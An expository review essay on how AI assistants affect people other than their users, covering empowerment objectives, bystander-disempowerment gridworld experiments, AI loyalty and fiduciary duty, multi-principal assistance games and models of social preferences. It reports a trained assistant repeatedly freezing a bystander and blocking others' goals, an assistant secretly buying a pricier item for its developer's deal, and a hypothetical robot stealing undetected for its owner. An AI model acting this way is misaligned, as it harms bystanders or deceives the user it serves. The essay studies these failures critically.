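
Here s is the current state, A is what the person does, and S′ is the state some steps later. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A certain outcome has 0 bits and a fair coin toss has 1. The formula gives how much knowing the person's action reduces uncertainty about the later state.

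*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with two people locked in separate rooms, only one of whom has a key. Suppose each person either tries the door or stays put, with equal probability. The person with the key ends up outside half the time, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about where they are. Knowing their action removes all of it, so their empowerment is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The other person stays inside whatever they do, so their empowerment is 0 − 0 = 0. If the first person's lock jams half the time, their empowerment drops to about 0.31 bits. If a guard tosses a coin to decide whether to let the second person out, that person is also outside half the time, but their empowerment is still 0 because their action makes no difference.

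Du and colleagues take the highest value that any pattern of actions could produce. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Myers, Ellis and colleagues instead calculate "effective empowerment" from how the person actually behaves, which is easier to estimate. Someone who has a key but never tries the door has 1 bit by the first measure and none by the second. Myers and colleagues prove that, over a long enough horizon, raising effective empowerment guarantees the person a higher minimum average reward. The proof assumes the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states and every state is reachable. Real goals are much less evenly spread, since most ways of rearranging a room are of no use to anybody.

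*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) extends the idea from grids to language models. It studies coding assistants, whose suggestions often begin well and then implement the wrong function. An assistant trained for empowerment, without human feedback, helped a simulated programmer solve more problems at the first attempt. The experiment included only one programmer, which was another language model.

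An empowering assistant doesn't need to assume that its user is selfish, because it doesn't need a model of the user's goals. But if only the user's empowerment counts, the objective implies the strong form of the one-user claim. The formula also doesn't distinguish between influence over one's own life and influence over someone else's. A husband who can read his wife's messages has more control over what happens next than one who can't, and if S′ includes her situation, the formula counts that extra control as a gain.

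### What happens to a bystander

Yang and colleagues studied a bystander who shares the user's surroundings but gets no help from the assistant. In their example, a manager's scheduling assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms and popular times. This gives the manager more freedom to plan and the rest of the team less, and the assistant need not represent the team's plans at all.

To measure the loss, they add up the bystander's empowerment over a whole episode, with slightly less weight on later steps. Call this total J. Bystander disempowerment is then the difference between two totals:

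D = J(with a reference assistant) − J(with the trained assistant)

If the bystander's total is 10 with the reference assistant and 7 with the trained one, D is 3. Any positive D counts as disempowerment. The user and the bystander follow the same rules of behaviour in both cases, so the difference comes from the assistant. In the experiments, the reference assistant acts at random.

Their main theorem concerns actions that raise the user's empowerment and lower the bystander's. Suppose the trained assistant takes 12 more of these actions than the reference assistant would, and each lowers the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.5, for a total loss of at least 6. If everything else the assistant does can raise it by at most 4, the bystander must end up worse off. The theorem does little more than add up these gains and losses, and it does not establish how often a trained assistant will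 choose such actions.

Yang and colleagues built 5×5 grids with walls and movable boxes. The simulated user and bystander each take the shortest route to a goal, score a point on arrival and get a new goal at random. An episode lasts 50 steps. They generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of capability and trained two assistants, neither of which had the bystander in its objective. One was trained to raise the user's empowerment and the other to help with the user's inferred goal.

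| What the assistant can do | Layouts with disempowerment: empowering assistant | Layouts with disempowerment: goal-inferring assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box, with no body on the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The gap between the two objectives could be due to chance in the top two rows, but it is far too large to be chance in the bottom two. More capable assistants were not always worse for the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that an empowering assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user, so it is less likely to choose one that obstructs someone else.

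The bystander lost influence in several ways. In one layout, the assistant could push boxes but not pull them. It pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander began trapped in a corner by a box. The assistant could have moved the box but left it there because the user never had a goal on that square.

The trapped bystander shows a weakness in the definition. The bystander would have been just as stuck with no assistant, but the layout counts as disempowerment because an assistant acting at random would sometimes have moved the box by accident. Some of the cases in the table may therefore be failures to help a stranger, which most people judge less harshly than blocking one. Comparing the assistant in each layout with one that does nothing would distinguish failures to help from blocking.

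### Why one assistant froze the bystander

Once the goal-inferring assistant could freeze the bystander, it did so repeatedly whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues hypothesize that the bystander's movements add noise that interferes with inferring the user's goal, and that freezing the bystander removes this noise. But according to their appendix, an assistant that pursues the user's goal can observe that goal. If so, the assistant had little to infer, and it may simply have learned that the user scored more when the bystander stayed still.

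The empowering assistant had less incentive to freeze the bystander. The program estimates the user's empowerment by simulating short futures in which the bystander moves at random. The estimate therefore already accounts for the bystander's movements, and stopping them raises it only a little.

So the assistant's restraint came from the estimation method and had nothing to do with the bystander's interests. A more accurate program might calculate that a frozen bystander will stay out of the user's way, which could restore the incentive to freeze one. The 27% may also overstate how well the trained assistant did, because the random assistant it was compared with could probably freeze the bystander too, and would then have done so fairly often.

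### Putting the bystander into the objective

An obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 other layouts, in which a person must pick up a key before entering the goal. An assistant trained only on the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. Across the same layouts, the user's reward fell significantly and the bystander's rose. Significance tests alone don't establish whether the bystander gained more than the user lost.

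The sum gives the two people equal weight, which is a choice and not a finding. With a weight of λ on the bystander, the objective becomes:

J(user) + λ × J(bystander)

Suppose that closing a doorway gives the user a total of 10 and the bystander 4, while leaving it open gives them 8 and 7. If the assistant gives the bystander's total a weight of λ, it leaves the doorway open when 8 + 7λ is greater than 10 + 4λ, that is, when λ is above two-thirds. If ten bystanders each lose 3 from the closed door, a weight of about 0.07 on each is enough to keep it open. At equal weights, the user of an assistant in a busy building counts no more than anyone else there, and might see little reason to pay for it.

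Yang and colleagues say that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise, and they leave the choice of weights open, though in practice somebody will make it. Users who set λ themselves can choose zero, and a developer competing for those users has an incentive to set it to zero for them. An employer is better placed to set a weight for a shared office, because it pays for the assistant and is also affected when the rest of the team can't find a room. A law could set a minimum weight. Under all of these arrangements, bystanders have no say unless someone consults them.

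Nobody had recorded Ben's gains and losses, which was one obstacle to giving his welfare its own weight. Empowerment avoids this obstacle because engineers can estimate it without asking about a bystander's goals, although they need to know what actions the bystander can take. Yang and colleagues point out that this becomes unrealistic with many bystanders. Bits are also a poor guide to how much a choice matters. A choice between two equally good corridors counts as 1 bit, and so does a choice between staying in a hospital and leaving it.

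The percentages in the table should not be applied to offices or homes. The program that generated the layouts crowded a few agents into 25 squares and boxed in the user at the start, so that there was something to help with. The simulations measured influence over where a person would be just three steps later, and the simulated bystander never complained, changed plans or found another room. Real colleagues do all of these, which could limit the harm or could start a contest in which everybody reserves rooms they may not need. The simulations do show that an assistant can restrict a bystander without any hostile instruction, and that the extent depends heavily on the objective. A shared code base would be a good next test, since programmers already use coding assistants every day, and Yang and colleagues mention assistants whose changes break other developers' work.

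### Loyalty to the user

Many lawyers and ethicists worry about the opposite failure, in which an assistant does too little for its user. In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) call a system loyal to the degree that its designers minimise and disclose conflicts of interest and put users' interests ahead of those of the system's creators and funders.

Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give a shopping example. A user asks an assistant to buy an item for less than $500. It finds one at $450 and another at $425, and buys the more expensive one because the company that runs the assistant has a deal with the seller. The user gets the item within budget and never learns that they could have saved $25. By the usual standards for AI companies, the assistant was helpful and did no apparent harm. A human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty, which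 requires an agent to act for the benefit of the principal, the person who appointed them.

Doctors and trustees owe fiduciary duties, which require loyalty to the people they serve. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that an assistant's developer owes users such a duty, because the developer controls how the assistant behaves and invites people to rely on it. Lange adds duties of care, good faith and candour. A conflict of interest breaches loyalty even if nobody suffers. For example, a trustee who puts the trust's money into a business she profits from is in breach even if the investment does well. Under these duties, a training signal that tracks users' benefit creates no conflict. Satisfaction ratings measure benefit imperfectly, and relying on them is mainly a failure of care, but it becomes disloyal if the developer leaves a known fault uncorrected because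 correcting it would reduce engagement. Measures of engagement tied to revenue create a direct conflict, and the developer must remove the conflict, prevent it from influencing decisions about users, or stop the activity.

Loyalty in this sense means serving the user's best interests, so it doesn't require flattery. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, likewise describe loyalty as optimising an estimate of the principals' best interests, backed by specific rules for particular situations. A loyal adviser could tell Ana to apologise if losing Ben would be bad for her, but Ben's interests would count only through their effect on hers. Lange describes duties that a developer owes its users, and leaves conflicts between users for later work.

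Russell argues against loyalty to one person in *Human Compatible* (2019), in a passage that the economist Robin Hanson quotes at length in a review, *Russell's Human Compatible*. Russell imagines that Harriet owns a robot, Robbie, that considers only her preferences. If she cares nothing for other people, Robbie might steal for her. If Harriet were liable for the damage, Robbie would just make sure its thefts went undetected. Even if Robbie broke no laws, it would push into queues and exploit every gap in the rules, which would be intolerable on a large scale. Russell thinks people mostly don't do this because they understand the moral principles behind the rules or aren't ingenious enough to find the gaps.

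Russell also rejects complete impartiality. In Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us*, Harriet comes home hungry from work and asks her altruistic robot, Robbie, for dinner. Robbie replies that people in Somalia need help more urgently, and leaves. Nobody would buy such a robot, so Russell concludes in the book that Robbie needs some extra loyalty to Harriet, perhaps in proportion to what she paid.

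Hanson objects that giving Harriet any extra weight brings back the original problem. The objection holds for queues. If Robbie pushes in front of five people and each customer takes a minute, Harriet saves five minutes and five people lose one minute each. The total is unchanged, so Robbie would push in if Harriet counted even slightly more than the others. The objection is weaker where other people lose more than she gains. If reserving three rooms to be sure of one saves her ten minutes but her colleagues lose an hour in total, Robbie would do it only if she counted for more than six times as much as each of them. A modest extra weight therefore rules out the most wasteful selfishness, but preventing simple transfers such as theft and queue-jumping requires a separate rule.

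Hanson also objects that Russell seems to imagine a world where only Harriet has a robot. If nearly everyone had one, he argues, the others would watch for cheating and coordinate to discourage it, and a smart robot would cause no more trouble than a smart human servant. This depends on most people having robots of similar ability and on violations being visible. But reserving too many rooms breaks no rule, and Yang and colleagues' bystander had no assistant. Giving the bystander one would be a simple test of Hanson's prediction. In a 2024 talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell conjectured that many machines all solving the assistance game would not get in each other's way, but he said that nobody had properly stated or proved this. It seems plausible for machines that all try to help everyone, but two assistants that are each loyal to one person will conflict whenever their users both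 want the last free room.

Advocates of fiduciary duty mostly want an assistant to put the user before the developer, while Russell mostly worries that it will put the user before everyone else. A designer can accept both concerns. Anthropic's constitution, for example, compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect others. The two camps disagree about conduct that is legal but bad for other people. Riedl and Desai would train an assistant to be loyal to its principal except where that breaks the law, and this rule permits most of what Russell fears.

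In another of Riedl and Desai's examples, an assistant buys a record player from the more expensive of two sellers because that seller has pledged to end animal cruelty. Riedl and Desai treat this as disloyal, since the developer's values have cost the user money, but someone who shares Russell's worry might welcome an assistant that gave some weight to animals. The worst part seems to be that the assistant acted secretly. It could easily have listed both offers, mentioned the pledge and let the user decide.

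Agency law does protect some outsiders. A seller who deals with an agent can find out whom the agent represents, and can sue an agent who exceeds their authority. Riedl and Desai want AI companies to add this kind of disclosure to their standards of honesty. They mention bots that book restaurant tables and resell them, leaving the restaurant with an empty table if the buyer doesn't appear. Their later article, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026), treats the law as a list of harms for engineers to prevent, because the penalties that deter human agents don't deter software. But these rules are designed for people who do business with the user, and they offer little to a colleague who can't find a meeting room.

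### One assistant with several principals

An assistant could serve everyone in a group instead of serving one person with some regard for the others. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance game to N people, each with a private reward function. The designer chooses a rule that combines these functions into one objective, such as their sum or the reward of whoever does worst. The people first demonstrate what they want, for example by operating the robot themselves. The robot infers their rewards and then acts on the combined objective.

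A person who is the only one an assistant serves has no reason to mislead it about their preferences. When several people share the assistant, each wants it to serve them, and may get a better result by misrepresenting what they prefer. Suppose Ana and Ben share an office, and an assistant watches where each of them sets the thermostat and then keeps it at the average. Ana likes 20 degrees and Ben likes 24, so honest settings produce 22. If Ana sets it to 16 on her turn, the average is 20, which is what she wants. Ben can respond by setting it to 28, and the assistant has then learned nothing reliable about either of them.

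Fickinger and colleagues produced the same effect on a 5×6 grid with three kinds of terrain. Two people each demonstrated one route, and the robot inferred a single reward function from both routes. One person valued the first kind of terrain at 0.9, the second at 1 and the third at 0. The other person's best strategy was to take the honest route if they valued only the first kind, but a misleading route worked better if they valued only the third.

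Better inference cannot fix this in general. Fickinger and colleagues adapt a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to cases where the demonstrations matter little compared with what the robot does later. They show that any deterministic method that gives everyone a best strategy, whatever the others do, must either restrict the robot to two possible courses of action or let one person dictate what it does. Economists often avoid such results by charging people for the losses that their reports impose on others, but few colleagues who share a thermostat would agree to pay each other over its setting.

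Another remedy is to make people lose reward when they lie, since they have to live with the results of their actions while demonstrating. Fickinger and colleagues give weight α to a person's reward during the demonstration and 1 − α to the reward from the robot's later actions. In the thermostat example, suppose Ana loses 1 point for each degree away from her ideal. For every degree she exaggerates, she loses α points now and gains at most (1 − α)/2 points later, because the average moves by only half a degree. Honesty is therefore her best strategy whenever α is greater than one-third, whatever Ben does. In a second paper that year under the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and Zhuang (2020) prove more generally that if people earn a large enough share of the total reward through their own work, the robot can learn their true preferences from that work. This result requires neither a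 dictator nor limiting the robot to two options.

This approach suits a shared workshop better than a chat assistant, where α is close to zero. A chat user can type that a room is desperately important without giving anything up, and Russell warns in the Science Focus article that people may exaggerate their needs to get a larger share from a utilitarian machine. The approach also helps only people the designer has made principals. Joint empowerment includes bystanders and does not depend on their goals, so they have no reason to misreport them. But because it ignores those goals, the version that Yang and colleagues tested gives equal weight to a bystander who urgently needs the doorway and to one who would never use it.

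## User models that include concern for others

An assistant that maximises empowerment doesn't need to predict what people want, but most assistants do. Predictions that assume a self-interested user are wrong whenever the user gives something up for somebody else. Economists and psychologists have several formulas for modelling a person who cares what others get, and a designer can put any of them into a user model without changing the rest of the system.

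### Three formulas

Let x be what a person receives and y what one other person receives, in money or points. A purely self-interested person has the utility U = x. The simplest replacement adds a welfare weight, λ:

U = x + λy

Here λ is how much this person values one unit for the other person, relative to one unit for themselves. It is 0 for a selfish person, 1 for someone who counts both equally, and negative for someone spiteful. In this formula λ describes the user's own concern for the other person, whereas in the earlier example of the quarrel, designers chose a λ for Ben.

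Psychologists use a similar measure called social value orientation, which expresses the balance as an angle, θ:

U = x cos θ + y sin θ

Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019) give four reference points for θ in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*. An egoistic person is at 0°, a prosocial person at 45°, an altruistic person, who ignores their own outcome, at 90°, and a competitive person, who wants to come out ahead, at −45°. Between −90° and 90°, dividing the formula in θ by cos θ gives the first formula with λ = tan θ, so the two formulas rank outcomes identically.

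The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a person who dislikes inequality:

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

The expression max(y − x, 0) is the amount by which the other person is ahead, or zero if they are not. The parameter α measures dislike of being behind, and β measures dislike of being ahead. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) explains that Fehr and Schmidt assume β is at least 0 and less than 1, since a person with a higher β would be willing to give money away until nobody had less. Fehr and Schmidt also assume that β is no greater than α, so people dislike being ahead no more than they dislike being behind.

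For someone who is ahead, the formula is equivalent to (1 − β)x + βy, and for someone who is behind, to (1 + α)x − αy. The weight on the other person's payoff is therefore positive until that person catches up and negative afterwards, whereas a welfare weight never changes sign in this way.

### Choices that separate the models

Suppose Ana receives a $10 refund for the cancelled holiday. She can split it 5/5 with Ben, or keep 8 and give him 2, and she chooses 5/5. The Fehr-Schmidt formula gives 5 for the even split and 8 − 6β for the other, so it explains her choice if β is above 0.5. Under social value orientation, 5 cos θ + 5 sin θ has to exceed 8 cos θ + 2 sin θ, which requires an angle above 45° or, equivalently, a welfare weight above 1. Ana would then have to care more about Ben's money than about her own. Inequality aversion seems the more natural explanation of an even split, but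 her choice is consistent with both models.

Now suppose the travel company offers compensation of either 5/5 or 6/9, with Ana's amount first. If α = 0.8 and β = 0.6, the Fehr-Schmidt value of 6/9 is 6 − 0.8 × 3 = 3.6, so Ana should choose 5/5. If θ = 50°, the even split is worth about 7.0 and 6/9 is worth about 10.8, so she should choose 6/9. The two choices together distinguish four kinds of person:

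| Model of Ana | 5/5 or 8/2 | 5/5 or 6/9 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interested (θ = 0°) | 8/2 | 6/9 |
| Competitive (θ = −45°) | 8/2 | 5/5 |
| Prosocial (θ = 50°) | 5/5 | 6/9 |
| Averse to inequality (α = 0.8, β = 0.6) | 5/5 | 5/5 |

The disagreement does not depend much on these particular values. Ana refuses 6/9 whenever α is above one-third, which it must be if β is above 0.5 and α is at least as large as β. She accepts at any angle from 45° to 90°. But if Fehr and Schmidt are wrong that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, someone could have β = 0.6 and α = 0.2, and would choose 5/5 and then 6/9, like the prosocial person. A third choice, between 5/5 and 5/9, would distinguish the two models. Ana's own payoff is the same either way, so any dislike of being behind favours 5/5 and any positive concern for Ben favours 5/9.

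The individualist assumption may well be wrong. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) had 73 students choose between pairs of payoffs, drawn at random from 1 to 5 points for each player, then tested 526 utility functions against their choices. The best function included separate terms for one's own payoff, the other person's payoff, being behind and being ahead, so neither concern for others nor dislike of inequality was enough alone. Most students gave some positive weight to a stranger's payoff but weighted their own about nine times as heavily. They also minded being ahead more than being behind.

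These students were playing for points and received course credit, so the ratio of nine to one may not apply when real money is involved, let alone when the other person is a friend. A quite different formula, based on gains and losses around the middle payoff of 3, also fitted 37 of the 73 better than the formula that fitted best overall. Results from earlier experiments were similarly mixed. In one that Capraro and colleagues review, 23% of people were perfectly selfish, 14% equalised payoffs, 6% maximised the total, and the other 57% fell somewhere between. A designer who gives every user the average parameters will therefore misdescribe many users.

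### Inferring concern from behaviour

To fit a formula to one person, a system has to work backwards from their actions. In inverse planning, an observer assumes that people choose sensibly, if imperfectly, and infers which goals would make the observed action sensible. Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same idea to sequences of actions, such as a drive or a shared task, to find the reward function that best explains them.

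Stanley and colleagues use Boltzmann rationality, the noisy choice rule behind many reward models. A temperature parameter, τ, sets how random the choices are. When τ is 1, the rule for two options is the Bradley-Terry formula. After each choice, the observer uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of every possible set of parameters.

Suppose a system compares only the last two models in the table, initially gives each a probability of 50%, and sets τ to 1. Ana's choice of 5/5 over 8/2 had a probability of 65% under inequality aversion and 59% under the prosocial model, so the probability of inequality aversion rises only to 52%. If she then chooses 5/5 over 6/9, which has a probability of 80% under inequality aversion and 2% under the prosocial model, the probability of inequality aversion rises to 97%. The system learns little from the first choice because both options total $10. Each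 dollar Ana gives Ben raises his payoff and also narrows the gap between them, so the system cannot determine which effect she wanted. Stanley and colleagues criticise the standard experiments on giving for this reason.

The method works fairly quickly when the choices are varied. In simulations, the observer's estimate of another player's altruism had a correlation of 0.89 with the true value after 24 random choices. The correlation was about 0.8 for the most erratic players. But the simulated observer knew each option's exact payoff, which an assistant seldom does.

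When the payoffs are unknown, a system has to infer what people enjoy as well as how much they care about each other. Suppose Ana always cooks vegetarian food when Ben visits. She may prefer it herself, or she may be cooking it for him. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, represent each person's effective reward as their own reward plus λ times the average of the others':

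Rᵢ = rᵢ + (λᵢ / (n − 1)) × Σ rₖ

Here rᵢ is what person i would want apart from any concern for others, λᵢ is that person's altruism, n is the size of the group, and the sum is over everyone else in the group. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that watching one group is generally not enough to determine people's own rewards, even if the observer knows how altruistic everyone is. Watching the same people in different groups can remove the ambiguity. If Ana cooks meat when Carla visits instead of Ben, the vegetarian meals were probably for Ben. In the best case, adding one person and observing three groups is enough.

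Villin and Dimitrakakis found that when a system fails to separate the two parts, an altruistic agent built from its estimates can end up working against the people it should help. For example, if Ana is angry and keeps cooking food that Ben dislikes, a system might conclude that this is her favourite food and help her cook more of it.

Their solution assumes that people know each other's rewards and that each person's λ is the same towards everyone. Both assumptions fit friendship poorly. Ana presumably cares more about Ben than about a new colleague. When the system observes her with the colleague instead, both the guest's tastes and her concern for the guest have changed, so either could explain a different meal. A model of a user with friends probably needs a separate λ for each relationship, and therefore many more observations.

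### Predicting other drivers

Road traffic is a convenient setting for testing these models, because cameras can record how cars move and drivers have to take account of what strangers want. Schwarting and colleagues used recordings of 92 merges onto a congested stretch of US Highway 101. They first learned from the data what drivers generally care about, such as progress and comfort. They then described each driver's concern for others as an angle, which represents the weight the driver gives to other people's interests relative to their own. For each car, their program generated the paths that drivers with different angles would take and chose the angle whose path best matched the car's actual path.

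| Model of other drivers | Error in predicted position (baseline = 1) |
|---|---|
| Each driver treats the others as obstacles | 1.000 |
| Drivers respond to one another, all egoistic | 0.947 |
| The same, with the best fixed angle for each interaction | 0.821 |
| The same, with an angle updated during the interaction | 0.753 |

The headline improvement of 25% includes the gain from modelling drivers as responding to one another. Compared with a model of egoistic drivers who also respond to one another, the model with the updated angle reduced the error by about 20%, which is still a substantial gain from adding one number per driver.

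The estimated angle may not measure how much a driver cares about others. In one merge, the estimate for the driver already in the lane was egoistic at two seconds, more prosocial at five seconds when the car dropped back, and egoistic again once the other car had merged. People's values don't normally change that fast. The driver may have noticed the merging car late, or dropped back to avoid a collision. Merging drivers also appeared more competitive than the others, but they were running out of lane, and most of them would presumably have looked more generous a minute later. The angle is useful for predicting the next few seconds, but storing it in a profile of the driver would be a mistake.

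*Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (2023) replaces the continuous angle with four types of driver. A prosocial driver, for example, gives a weight of one-half each to their own reward and the average reward of the other vehicles. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) puts the angle into the car's own objective, so that the car will yield to a pedestrian. Modelling other people's concern for others is a separate decision from building such concern into the system's own objective. A car could model every other driver as generous and use this to push in front of them, just as an assistant could recognise Ana's concern for Ben and exploit it.

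### When the wording changes the choice

All the formulas so far depend only on who gets what. Capraro and colleagues review many experiments in which people's choices change while the payoffs stay the same. In one, the economist John List gave one player $10 and another $5, and let the first give away up to $5. About 70% gave something, most often $2.50. When List added the option of taking $1 from the other player, only 20% took it, but giving nothing became the most common choice. A payoff-based model can't explain this, because someone who prefers giving $2.50 to giving nothing should still prefer it when an option they don't want is added. The option of taking money seems to have made giving nothing look restrained rather than mean.

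The names given to a game or its options have similar effects. People cooperated at different rates in the same game depending on whether experimenters called it the "community game" or the "Wall Street game". When people had to choose between an equal division and an unequal one with a larger total, calling the equal one "more fair" made them more likely to choose it, and calling the unequal one "more generous" made them less likely to. Some people also tell the truth when lying would earn them more, and people choose differently between the same sums of money when no lie is involved.

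Capraro and colleagues conclude that people have moral preferences, meaning preferences for doing what they think is right, and that the language describing an action can activate them. A simple way to include this is to add a term for the action itself:

U = V(x, y) + m(a)

V is any of the payoff formulas, and m(a) is the moral value the person attaches to action a as described. Suppose Ana's β is 0.4. Keeping $8 is then worth 8 − 0.4 × 6 = 5.6 to her, more than the 5 she gets from an even split. If a payment app describes the same option as "take $3 of Ben's half" and this wording makes it feel 1 point worse, its value falls to 4.6 and she splits the money evenly. A system that ignored the wording would estimate her β as below 0.5 from her choice under the first description and above 0.5 from her choice under the second.

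Assistants write many of the descriptions that their users respond to. If an assistant calls an apology "backing down" and Ana rejects it, the assistant has partly produced the preference it then records. Asking her the same question in several wordings would at least show how stable her answer is.

If researchers choose m after seeing the results, it can explain almost anything, but the approach becomes testable when they measure m separately. Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber, for example, paid people to guess which choices others would call socially appropriate, and found that these ratings could account for the effect of List's extra option. Some framing effects are also fragile. Several experiments failed to confirm that people are more generous when they decide how much to take from another player than when they decide how much to give. The broader case doesn't depend on that result. A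 large study cited by Capraro and colleagues found that eight standard measures of prosocial behaviour formed three nearly unrelated groups, for altruism, punishment and dislike of inequality, so a single angle or weight is unlikely to summarise a person's prosocial behaviour.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

Observing real people in many groups and with many wordings is slow, so researchers increasingly use language models to simulate them. Many of these tests use the public goods game. Each player can keep their money or put some into a shared pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among the players. If there are four players and the experimenter doubles the pot, each player gets back only 50 cents of every dollar they contribute, but everyone does better if all contribute than if no one does.

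Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, found that GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 single-round games, while o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, contributed in only 20. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's contributions fell much less with extended reasoning, from 99 to 93. Companies have since replaced these models, so the rates are mostly of historical interest, but the comparison still shows that a simulated population can look generous or selfish depending on which model a researcher uses. Kumar and colleagues found in trust games that training documents can have a similar effect.

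Language models that match people's behaviour at the start of a game may not match it later. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) compared twelve open-weight models with published results for people, using 9,115 runs across five kinds of game. In a ten-round public goods game, people typically contribute about half their money at first and about 15% by the end. Eight of the eleven models with enough data came within 10 percentage points of the human figure in the first round, but none did in the last. Seven contributed more at the end than at the start. The contributions of a short program that contributes when others do fell from 48% to 7%, much as people's do.

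The models were also sensitive to details that carry no information. Listing the two actions in reverse order reduced one model's cooperation in a repeated dilemma by 58 percentage points and another's by 40. Describing the agents as self-interested eliminated cooperation in two models. Letting players pay to punish each other raises contributions in human experiments but lowered them in four of nine models. Bin Tareaf concludes that such simulations support exploratory claims at most, with the partial exception of simulations of how groups settle on a shared name for something.

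All twelve models ran on a single consumer graphics card, so they are far smaller than the leading commercial models, and only one had been trained to reason. Larger models may do better, but a developer who wants to use them as simulated users to test whether an assistant damages cooperation first has to show that they do, in the final rounds as well as the opening ones. With some of the twelve models, the test results could suggest that a group was thriving when real people would have stopped contributing.

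Better descriptions of people make simulations of their behavior somewhat more accurate. In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built profiles from records of how real participants had behaved, then simulated new participants playing under new rules. A profile with one well-chosen feature matched the human results better than no profile or a general-purpose persona, and adding more features brought no clear benefit. When profiles from one type of game were used for another type, the predictions were sometimes worse than with no profile. The study measured how well simulations matched whole populations, so it does not show that a profile could predict what Ana would do.

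### Promises, roles and acting as a "we"

Suppose Ana had promised Ben half of any refund. She chooses 5/5 over 8/2, and the system infers a β above 0.5. If Ben then releases her from the promise, she may well choose 8/2 instead. The formula would not predict this change, because the payoffs are the same. Sen would call her motive "commitment". Roles cause a similar problem. A club treasurer who divides a refund equally among the members is doing her job, so the division is little evidence of how much she likes them. A moral term could include either motive, but only if the system has information about the promise or the job, which it cannot infer from the amounts.

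Relationships also involve more than concern. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, point out that colleagues can be strongly invested in each other's success and still have a formal relationship. Their model of a pair deciding what to do together includes the cost of effort and a separate cost of discomfort:

discomfort = risk × (1 − I)^γ

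Risk is how much the action exposes the two people to each other, I is their intimacy on a scale from 0 to 1, and γ controls how quickly intimacy reduces the discomfort. Suppose two people want to share a burrito. Biting from the same end has a risk of 6, while fetching a knife has no risk but takes 2 units of effort. With γ = 1, the discomfort of sharing bites is 4.8 for a pair with an intimacy of 0.2, so they fetch the knife. For a pair with an intimacy of 0.9, the discomfort is only 0.6, so they share bites. Someone who sees two people sharing bites can infer that they are close, unless fetching a knife would have taken so much effort that even colleagues would have shared bites.

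In six experiments with 1,554 people, participants read short stories like this one and judged the characters' desires, circumstances or relationship. A language model listed what else the pair could have done and rated each option, and a probability model made the inferences. Its predictions correlated at about 0.99 with participants' average judgments, though averaging over many people and stories makes a high correlation easier to reach. Because the characters were fictional, the study shows what people infer about relationships but not how often they are right. A version of the model that left out discomfort could not infer intimacy, however much the characters wanted the food.

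The model treats the pair as a single planner, which Chen and colleagues call a "we-agent". Philosophers and economists have developed a related account of how people choose, called team reasoning. Someone who reasons as a member of a team asks what the team should do and then does their part, instead of asking what they should do individually, given what the others will probably do.

This differs from caring about the other person. For example, if Ana and Ben lose each other in a city, each has to decide whether to wait at the museum or the station. Meeting at the museum is worth 10 to each, meeting at the station 5, and missing each other 0. If Ana expects Ben to go to the station, she should go there too, however much she cares about him, and he may reason the same way about her. Raising λ for both does not help. If each instead asks which plan is best for the two of them, the answer is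 the museum.

Capraro (2013), in *A Model of Human Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, presents a related mathematical model in which players forecast what would happen if they acted as a coalition. In one prisoner's dilemma, two players each earn 15 cents if both cooperate and 5 cents if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 20 cents and the other nothing. Each player therefore earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. Capraro compares the 5 cents a player could gain by leaving the coalition with the 10 cents they would lose if the other player left too, and sets the chance of leaving at 5 / (5 + 10), or one-third. The coalition is then worth two-thirds of 15 cents, or 10 cents, which is more than the 5 cents from mutual defection. Players accept only strategies that give both of them at least 10 cents on average, and the model predicts that each will cooperate half the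 time. In experiments, people cooperated 58% of the time in one version and 65% in another. The two versions had the same payoffs and differed only in presentation, which neither this model nor the others based on payoffs can account for.

Capraro and colleagues list two further problems with team reasoning. Most versions assume that the team wants the largest total, so they can't explain why anyone shares a fixed sum. Ana's choices of 5/5 and 8/2 both total 10, so such a team reasoner would be indifferent between them. These versions also can't explain why people reject an insulting offer when rejecting it leaves both sides with nothing. A team's goals could include fairness, but someone would have to specify how much it counts.

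Team reasoning also doesn't specify who belongs to the team. Ana may think of "we" as herself and Ben, or as herself and the friends who have taken her side, and the second team could treat Ben as badly as a selfish individual would. An assistant that hears only from Ana can't safely assume that Ben sees himself as part of the same team as her. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their single planner, which cannot represent two people who disagree about what their relationship is, or one who goes along reluctantly.

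## Objectives built on well-being and care

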